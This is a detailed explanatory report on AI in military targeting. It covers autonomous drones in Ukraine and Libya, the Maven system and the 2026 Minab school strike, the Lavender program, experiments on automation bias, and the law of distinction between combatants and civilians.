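In most drone attacks, a person still seems to pick the target. Meduza reports that until the summer of 2026 both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto targets that an operator had already chosen. This is less clear for longer-range weapons. A defence source told Janes (2026), a military publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, most of them with "AI guidance and targeting". Janes describes the munition as able to detect, track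 and engage targets autonomously, but that doesn't show how often operators let it choose the target.

The best-known earlier case is similarly ambiguous. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, among other weapons, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel called the drones lethal autonomous weapons, programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator. Many news outlets took this as the first killing by an autonomous drone. But the panel didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had selected its own target in any particular attack, or that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer, STM, maintained that an operator had to choose the target. Attacking without a data connection doesn't show that a drone selected its own target, because a drone with target lock can also do so after an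 operator has chosen the target.

### Defending against a drone with no link

Jamming control links does not affect a drone that flies without one, and defenders cannot detect such a drone by listening for radio traffic. Those in Zaporizhzhia have turned to physical barriers, hanging about 385 kilometres of netting over roads, which can catch a drone however it is guided, and propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

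The sheeting is meant to change the tank's outline enough that the software's confidence score falls below the threshold. Nobody seems to have published a test of it. Even if it works, it may not work for long, because Russian engineers could train the software on pictures of covered tanks. A drone that fails to recognise one tank could also attack another object on its list, and the people near that object would be no safer. Sheeting around the tanks would not have helped the people beside the apartment building on 6 July.

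The city's defenders also use interceptor drones, which people still pilot, according to Spider's Web. Elsewhere in Ukraine, interceptors increasingly use target lock against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), the lock helps interceptors reach their targets despite bad weather or jamming. The operator still has to be sure the object is a Shahed.

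## When software lists targets faster than people can verify them

American staff preparing for the first day of the war on Iran, 28 February 2026, had more than a thousand targets to check, whereas an operator who sends an interceptor at a Shahed drone has one object to identify. The staff managed the targets with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that still leaves people to approve each attack. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage with software. The data company Palantir builds the current version.

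### From raw data to a proposed strike

Maven starts by collecting data. In 2024 the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The sources include satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted signals and documents.

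The software then combines these sources on one map. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said his people had spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Image classifiers search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can also ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the system rank the targets by strategic importance. Once a user picks a target, an algorithm uses distance, fuel and time to strike to rank the aircraft, ships or units that could attack it. The user chooses one, orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. Maven can then process the damage reports and produce a new list within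 minutes.

Maven also includes a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, but published accounts differ on what it did in the war. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it scanned and summarised documents. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. An analyst who receives a suggested target only has to accept or reject it, instead of using summaries to find one.

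A person can intervene when confirming a label, choosing a target, choosing a weapon and giving the order. How much they can recognise depends on how the target entered the system. If a classifier has just found a vehicle in live video, the analyst can look inside the yellow box and disagree with the label. But many targets come from existing records, such as the list of Iranian military sites CENTCOM has built up over decades. For these, the user may see only a point on a map and a designation somebody else assigned years ago. Albergotti reports that the military's AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, so image recognition may have mattered little for the fixed sites on that list.

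CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without making the analysis less rigorous. The evidence for the speed is good. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the comparison doesn't show how many of the targets were wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians.

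### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose staff have to verify 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If each target takes 30 minutes, the work takes 500 analyst-hours. That requires about 21 people working all 24 hours without a break, or 63 people each working one eight-hour shift.

| Time spent on each target | Total for 1,000 targets | People working non-stop for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
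| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 84 |

An analyst could use half an hour to compare a recent satellite image with an older one, look the place up on a public map and search a second database. A review counts as human approval even if it lasts twenty seconds, which is enough time to read the designation and agree with it.

Software that does the collecting should leave people more time to analyse, but an army can use it to cut staff instead. Suppose we take Cukor's 3 per cent literally and each of the two cells from the exercise comparison handles 1,000 targets in a day of 12-hour shifts. The 2,000 people would have 720 hours for analysis, or about 43 minutes per target. The 20 people would have 240 hours, or about 14 minutes per target, even if Maven did all the collecting. These numbers are rough, and far more than 20 people prepared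 the attack on Iran, but they show how a more efficient office can end up examining each target less.

The American campaign struck targets fastest on its first day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day. If verifying each target took one person half an hour, about seven people would have to be working at all hours.

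None of these staffing figures is large for the US military. Real verification needs specialists and could take days for a difficult site, but the military could have staffed a basic second look at every target. Most of the work on fixed sites could also have started long before the bombing. Unlike a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, the planners were working to a deadline their own side had set.

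### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Many outlets have retold it, so their agreement adds little confirmation, but CNN, the Associated Press and the *New York Times* found their own sources for parts of it.

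The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. The Decoder describes that database as a system from the 1980s that depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

Meanwhile the site had changed. A wall between the school and the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, following Bloomberg, reports that by around 2017 the school had walls and separate entrances, and that images from 2018 showed bright paint, a football field and markings for children's activities. The school also had a website and appeared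 on Google Maps, according to the Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. The people who developed the target never learned what the analyst had found. Bloomberg's sources mention only modifications to the site, but a US official quoted in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* said that one analyst had identified the building as a school.

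The *New York Times* reported that targeting officials had relied on satellite images about seven years old that didn't show the school. But an image from 2019 ought to have shown the wall and the football field. The images may have been somewhat older, or the reviewers may have seen a walled yard with markings and not recognised what it was.

The New Indian Express, also drawing on Bloomberg, reports that after negotiations with Iran collapsed, staff planning for the war had a matter of days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Preparing target lists, including assessing whether each target suited the operation's aims, had taken hours in earlier conflicts. With Maven, much of that work took minutes, according to Zee News.

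In July Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, recalled CNN's earlier finding that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. If CNN is right, somebody was prompted to check the intelligence again and chose not to. But Bloomberg's sources describe reviewers who were highly confident that the site was military. The two accounts could both be true if the commanders who dismissed the warnings were not the people who vouched for the site.

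Some CENTCOM personnel also expected Maven to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, though it isn't clear why. Maven could have compared the old record with the 2019 note only if it had access to both, and the published accounts don't establish that it did. They also differ on how the school got on the day's list. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended attacking the site, among others. The Slovenian account says staff entered the site into Maven along with many other potential targets. Neither claims that the software ordered the strike.

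Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target. If all of them relied on the same wrong designation, their agreement was worth little more than a single check. US doctrine offers an optional step called target vetting, which tests whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether CENTCOM vetted the target.

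Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. These teams map where civilians are and propose ways to attack that are less dangerous to them. CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. At half an hour per target, one person would need more than 62 eight-hour days to look at 1,000 targets, while ten people would need just over six. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that staffing cuts had also stopped updates to the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, which were already well known to be out of date.

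Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and the school's staff started phoning parents to fetch their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son, left for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Anyone watching the building would have seen families coming and going, but no published account suggests that anyone was watching. A crew can launch a Tomahawk at a fixed site without seeing it, so the people who prepared the file had the last chance to recognise the school.

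### The dead and the inquiries

Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 students, 26 teachers and the unborn child of one of the teachers. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182, according to Cohen. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gave at least 175. The best-supported count is from Airwars, which spent months identifying 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the full toll between 157 and 168.

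The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Within a week of the attack, analysts had completed two stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, commanders had not ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. An American official told CNN that a separate investigation had replaced it. The investigating officer, a general from outside CENTCOM, submitted findings in April, and CENTCOM kept them for further examination.

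In October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* relayed a Bloomberg story that senior officials intended to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the congressional elections. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. The report was still unpublished in late November, according to Lebanon 24's summary of an article in *The Atlantic*. In 2021 the Pentagon accepted responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul within a month of the strike.

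In September a fact-finding mission reporting to the United Nations Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times reports that the mission accused the United States of "launching indiscriminate attacks" in Minab and in a second strike the same day, while EconoTimes quotes the crime as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The first phrase suggests an attack that failed to distinguish civilians from military targets, and the second suggests an attack aimed at the school itself. An attacker who aims at a school believing it is a barracks doesn't clearly fit either description. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

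The White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, replied that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility for the strike on the school, though CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that preliminary findings "correlated" the strike with American forces. President Trump said in the summer that he didn't think "it was us".

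### Rival explanations

Officials told the *New York Times* in March that the probable cause was "human error in wartime", not new technology. Albergotti's sources agreed, and blamed the people who study satellite images and compile target lists. American forces made similar mistakes before Maven existed, and Crootof (2026) cites the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Human error would explain very well how a school came to be listed as a military site, since an old record can mislead planners whether or not they use AI. It wouldn't explain why the record stayed uncorrected despite so many later chances to fix it.

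Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because software can compare far more images than people can and a simple web search would have found the school. That may be true of a system set up to make such checks, but Maven was in use and apparently wasn't making them.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for vouching for the data in Maven or spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data. Palantir's denial is plausible. Some staff thought Maven was checking for outdated intelligence, while Palantir regarded that as the military's job, so the check could have been missed without any software failure. Bainbridge warned of this problem in 1983, when she described operators who don't know which tasks the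 computer is handling.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the function said it had already found anomalies. Such a check might have been technically possible before the strike. Nobody has published how many bad records the function misses, and staff who hear that Maven now checks the data have more reason to stop checking it themselves.

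Critics put more of the blame on the pace that the software allowed. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, worries that approval could become a formality as people come to rely on the machine's output. The next section covers experiments on this tendency, called automation bias. Palantir's executives advertise the pace. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that AI had let American forces carry out more than twice as many strikes a day with significantly fewer analysts, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*.

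This reading explains why several safeguards failed in the same few days, and why the same error rate becomes more dangerous as target lists grow. If one record in 200 is badly wrong, a list of 100 targets has about a 40% chance of containing at least one such mistake, while a list of 1,000 will contain five on average. CSIS estimates that the first day's total was ten times what had been possible before Maven. Without Maven, commanders would have had to leave most of the list for later, giving staff more time to find the mistakes. Nobody can say whether the Minab compound would have been among the first hundred targets.

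The weakness of the critics' case is that software doesn't set the pace of a war. The administration demanded an overwhelming first day, and CENTCOM could have assigned more people to check targets. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who formerly directed Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also warned Albergotti about "short-circuiting critical human review".

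On the published evidence, the stale record was the decisive error, because correcting it would have been enough to take the school off the list. But targeting staff had good reason to expect stale records. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. An armed force that knows this and multiplies its daily strikes by ten must also expand its checking, but CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had lost nine of its ten people.

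### Lavender and the listing of people

Israel's forces were also striking Iran fast, with more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March. Sources told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Israeli forces were using Maven too. The best-known Israeli case, however, is from Gaza and involves a list of people.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a program called Lavender that scored Gaza's residents on how closely they resembled known militants, using information such as their contacts and how often they changed phones. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the person was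 a man.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour each, the list would take 18,500 hours. Confirming that the target is a man catches a mistake if the person is a woman or a child, but not if the program has wrongly marked a man as a fighter.

According to Abraham's sources, the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. If the sample was representative, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people, though the army didn't attack everyone on the list. This failure differs from the one at Minab, where the American reviewers seem to have believed that the school was a base. The Israeli officers, on this account, knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong but didn't know which.

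The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. If so, analysts recognised the targets and Lavender only helped them find information. The two accounts differ more about what officers did with the software's output than about the software itself. No outside body has been able to inspect the records.

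More time to verify would also help less with a list of people than with a list of buildings. A recent photograph would have shown the school's playground, but no photograph shows whether a man belongs to an armed group. Information about his location goes out of date within hours. Abraham's sources described another program that alerted officers when a man on the list came home, and said that the military sometimes bombed the house after he had left, killing the family inside.

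## Whether the person who approves still checks

Giving officers half an hour for each target instead of twenty seconds helps only if they use the time to look for mistakes, and people who supervise a machine that is usually right often don't. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the early 1990s, mostly with students, pilots and doctors, and few of their experiments involved military personnel.

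### Two errors and their opposite

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst approves a strike on a bus that software has labelled a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something, such as a clinic beside the target, because the software didn't flag it.

In 1999, the American psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when a computer aid fails. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The instruments were always right, but the aid occasionally failed. When it failed to mention an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When it recommended an action that the instruments contradicted,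 the students followed the recommendation about two times in three.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable, and it can be just as deadly. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the Vincennes as an example because, they say, Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected this. Fogarty's investigation doesn't support that version, because Aegis left the identification to the crew.

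A person is biased toward a machine's advice when they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, or ignore evidence that it is wrong in a particular case. Accepting the advice is not itself a sign of bias, because someone who knows that a classifier is right more often than they are should usually accept it. An experiment that counts only mistakes can miss the bias, since a person who approves ten correct proposals without looking at any of them makes no mistakes.

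Officers may also skip a check because their orders let them. Kahn and colleagues attribute that failure to the senior commanders who write the procedures. Early accounts said Israeli officers had only seconds to review Lavender's output. Citing later *Washington Post* reporting, Kahn and colleagues think those accounts were probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training officers to be more sceptical would have changed little.

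### Why people stop checking

People learn to trust a machine from its record. Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues showed this in 2003 by asking students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain around a US Army base, with help from an automated detector. The students trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. When the experimenters explained why it might make mistakes, the students relied on it more, even when this wasn't warranted.

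Targeting staff rarely see the software's mistakes, so their trust can keep growing on a record that nobody has examined. That record may also come from a place quite unlike the one where the software is now used. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that nobody can reliably predict how trained software will behave in conditions unlike its training data. A year of correct labels in a desert is therefore poor evidence that the software will label correctly in a city.

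Busy people also check less. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested this in a simulator in 2007 with 42 US Navy personnel. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight, redirecting them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. At 16 missiles, performance fell significantly on three measures, as did the operators' awareness of the situation. The results suggested that performance deteriorates once people are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. In an earlier study with the same kind of simulator, some operators became so absorbed in answering instant messages that they neglected the missiles.

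These studies measured how much work an operator can handle, not whether operators would approve a bad recommendation. Cummings argued in 2004 that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure makes this worse. Together, the studies and her argument give an army a reason to limit how many decisions one person supervises, even if each decision looks easy.

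Loss of skill through lack of practice takes longer to appear. The best recent evidence comes from medicine, where a 2025 study followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, they found at least one growth in 28 per cent of patients before it was introduced and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study only compared the two periods, so some other change between them may explain the drop. American senators are worried about a similar effect in the armed forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a draft defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI use affects "essential warfighter skills".

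Rejecting the machine's proposal can also be harder and riskier for an officer than accepting it. Accepting may take only the press of a button, while rejecting may mean having to explain the decision and delay everyone waiting for it. An officer who rejects a target that turns out to be a launcher and later kills people bears the blame alone, whereas the blame for approving a target that turns out to be a school is shared with the software and everyone who handled the file. These incentives are plausible in a headquarters, though no experiment seems to have measured them there.

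### Cadets and the general public

Kahn and colleagues ran the most direct test on a military group. In May 2025, they had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy by comparing the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds, and the pictures showed less of the aircraft in the last five.

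The cadets answered first, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still being tested.

The comparison group came from an earlier run of the same experiment. Horowitz and Kahn had tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Kahn and colleagues used the 702 people in that sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

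| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Chance of following wrong AI advice, after statistical adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still being tested | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the other group to follow wrong advice from the AI. This estimate covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer themselves. It is based on 20 mistakes by cadets, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 4 and 12 per cent, but the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

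The cause of the difference is less clear. Members of the public scored barely better than chance in the practice rounds, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores doesn't remove the difference, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The public also took the test in 2022, before chatbots had given many people experience of AI errors. The cadets were volunteers, and nearly three quarters of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample. West Point's teaching on AI may well have helped, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove it.

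The experimenters also interpret the cadets' greater willingness to follow an adviser described as well tested as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the claim about testing, but right and wrong advice had been assigned at random, so this adviser was no more accurate than the other. An officer who relies on a supplier's claims in the same way will be well calibrated only if the claims are true.

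The result for algorithm aversion is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, much more often than they followed wrong advice. However, that figure appears to include cadets who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it, which is not a rejection of advice. With 236 cadets each completing five easier rounds, and AI advice in four of the nine equally likely conditions, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice. The analysis includes 516. If it had kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet, it would have included about half as many.

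Even the firmer result applies to a narrow task. The participants were cadets rather than serving officers, nobody would die if they were wrong, and the design couldn't measure errors of omission. They also had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst who opens an image with a yellow box already drawn around a vehicle can't form an independent opinion first.

A 2023 experiment on breast X-rays suggests how much that order could matter. Twenty-seven radiologists saw each image together with a category supposedly suggested by AI. When the suggestion was right, they chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time, and even the most experienced only 46 per cent. The task is too different from the cadets' for a direct comparison, but the radiologists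 were professionals doing familiar work.

### What happens as the machine improves

People can become worse at catching a machine's failures when its performance never varies. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 24 people do three flight tasks at once. Automation handled one of these, spotting and correcting engine faults. Its performance stayed constant, either good or poor, for some participants and alternated between the two for others. Participants caught 82 per cent of its failures when its performance varied and only 33 per cent when it was constant. In a second experiment, people who had nothing else to do had little trouble catching the failures.

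A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found the same pattern across several studies. According to Kahn and colleagues, the review found that people consistently made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. They conclude that greater accuracy increases the bias. The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the two kinds of automation differed in consistency as well as accuracy.

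Experiments on visual search give a separate reason to expect the effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything give up searching sooner. An analyst looking for wrong labels faces the same problem if the software improves from one wrong label in ten to one in a thousand.

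The remaining mistakes may also be harder to see. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are often plausible but false outputs, and engineers usually fix the obvious ones first. An army that upgrades its software therefore can't assume its officers will catch the same share of errors as before. The total number of errors may still fall, since the machine makes fewer of them. But a safety case that multiplies the new machine's error rate by the rate at which officers missed the old machine's errors will underestimate how many get through.

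Deliberately making a good machine perform worse some of the time would be a poor solution, because each extra failure in targeting could be an attack on the wrong people.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to tell people how reliable the machine is. Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested this in 2009 with a simulated infantry aid that sends a coded challenge and shows either "friend" or "unknown". A soldier using it needs to know how often an "unknown" is actually hostile. The researchers gave this information to half of the 24 participants. Those participants matched their readiness to shoot to the aid's reliability more closely than the others, who had to work it out for themselves.

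A 2011 follow-up by Heather Neyedli and colleagues found that people used the information better when the display combined it with the target's identity than when it showed the two separately. Both experiments put ordinary volunteers in the role of soldiers, and the experimenters knew the reliability levels exactly because they had set them. A real unit may have only a figure from last year's trials, and the Patriot crews' experience suggests how misleading an unanswered challenge can be in unfamiliar conditions.

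The most promising change for image analysis is probably to have people judge an image themselves before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested versions of this in 2021 with 199 people recruited online, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. All three groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw it immediately with an explanation, but they also liked these designs less. In the West Point experiment, everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the results can't show how much that order helped.

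An independent look takes time and helps only if the person has something to look at. It would suit an analyst checking whether a vehicle is a launcher, but would do little for a C-RAM operator or an officer who sees only a point on a map.

Explanations from the machine are a weak substitute for independent verification. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, finds that the best designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely. Similarly, Dzindolet found that an explanation increased people's reliance on an automated aid whether or not that reliance was warranted.

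Planting known errors makes errors less rare for the people checking. Airport security software already inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, and supervisors can see which ones a screener misses. In a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed fewer rare targets after short sessions with many targets and full feedback. A headquarters could similarly plant wrong labels or outdated records in its target files. There seems to be no published trial of this with targeting staff. It would need a secure way to remove the planted files before anyone acted on them, and it would catch only the kinds of mistake that the people planting them had thought of.

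Training helps, but unevenly. In 2008 Jennifer Elin Bahner and colleagues gave 24 engineering students an aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated life-support system. Those who had seen it make mistakes during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, but not errors of omission, where they miss a problem the aid hasn't flagged.

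The same experiment compared pairs with individuals and found that pairs were as likely to follow wrong advice and to miss what the automation failed to report. This is discouraging for armies that rely on several signatures, although the and participants were students sitting at the same simulator. A second reviewer who starts from different sources and doesn't know the first one's answer might do better than the reviewers of the Minab file, who seem to have all worked from the same wrong designation.

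Researchers have tested very little of this on military users. The West Point experiment varied the description of the adviser, and its results are consistent with a benefit from training. The experiments on displays, answering first, exposure to errors and paired reviewers all used civilians, mostly on tasks unrelated to targeting. These findings concern attention and trust, which probably aren't completely different in military personnel, but the size of any benefit in a headquarters is unknown.

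### Whether a fast approval is control

At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If proposals arrive faster than anyone can verify them, the person approving can still reject them but has no good way to know which ones to reject.

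No serving commander testified at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts. The closest thing to a military reply comes from Admiral Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* quotes him as saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He also said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

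Cooper's statement settles who has the authority to decide, but the witnesses were asking what that person could know. A House bill would require a human to make the final decision on lethal force (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). A C-RAM operator who presses the button to fire at a shell they can't see arguably already meets that requirement.

A better defence of current practice is that commanders remain accountable for what they approve and can slow the process down. Accountability does affect how people check. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer errors of both kinds. But they knew this beforehand and had working instruments to consult. An officer with twenty seconds and one source may be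 just as anxious to make the right decision but have no means of doing so.

It also counts against commanders if they could have slowed down and didn't. Human Rights Watch argues in *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) that an army that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets can't use the lack of time to excuse skipping legal precautions. This is hard to dispute when the army set the deadline itself.

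War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* doubts that slowing down is realistic. It argues that Western armies can't keep their present standard of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and should agree now on which judgements must stay human while using the same technology to improve oversight. Software could, for instance, search for evidence that each target is wrong as well as for new targets. That might find mistakes that a hurried officer would miss, but the officer would then be relying on a second system, and the experiments give little reason to expect people to check it more carefully than the first.

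Commands could learn much more about their reviewers from their own systems than from laboratory studies. These systems could record how long each person spent on a file, which sources they opened and how often they refused a proposal. No such figures from the Iran campaign seem to be public. A refusal rate close to zero could mean that the proposals were excellent or that nobody was reading them. Planting errors in some proposals would help to distinguish the two, by showing whether reviewers catch them.

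## Telling combatants from civilians

Even a reviewer who has time to check the software's labels, and habitually does so, has to know what to look for. A careful look at the picture may be enough to show that the software has mistaken a bus for a rocket launcher, but the picture may show nothing that bears on whether it is lawful to attack a man labelled as a fighter.

### What the law asks the attacker to establish

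Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. A companion treaty, Additional Protocol II, covers civil wars. The United States and Israel have joined neither treaty, but both countries accept the basic rule of distinction as binding on every state.

Combatants are broadly the members of a state's armed forces, except for medical personnel and chaplains. The enemy may attack them at any time, even when they are asleep in their barracks, unless they are hors de combat, meaning captured, surrendering or incapacitated. Everyone outside the armed forces is a civilian, and an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as a civilian.

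Civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do military harm or hurt protected people, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. A villager who phones in corrections for a mortar crew meets all three conditions, but a baker who sells the crew bread does not. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025) lists keeping lookout, carrying supplies to combat units and laying improvised bombs as other acts that can count but are hard to detect.

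Whether a person is protected from attack depends on timing as much as conduct. A farmer who shoots at a patrol regains his protection once he has stopped and gone home. But the enemy may attack his neighbour, a full-time fighter in an organised armed group, even while both men are working on their farms.

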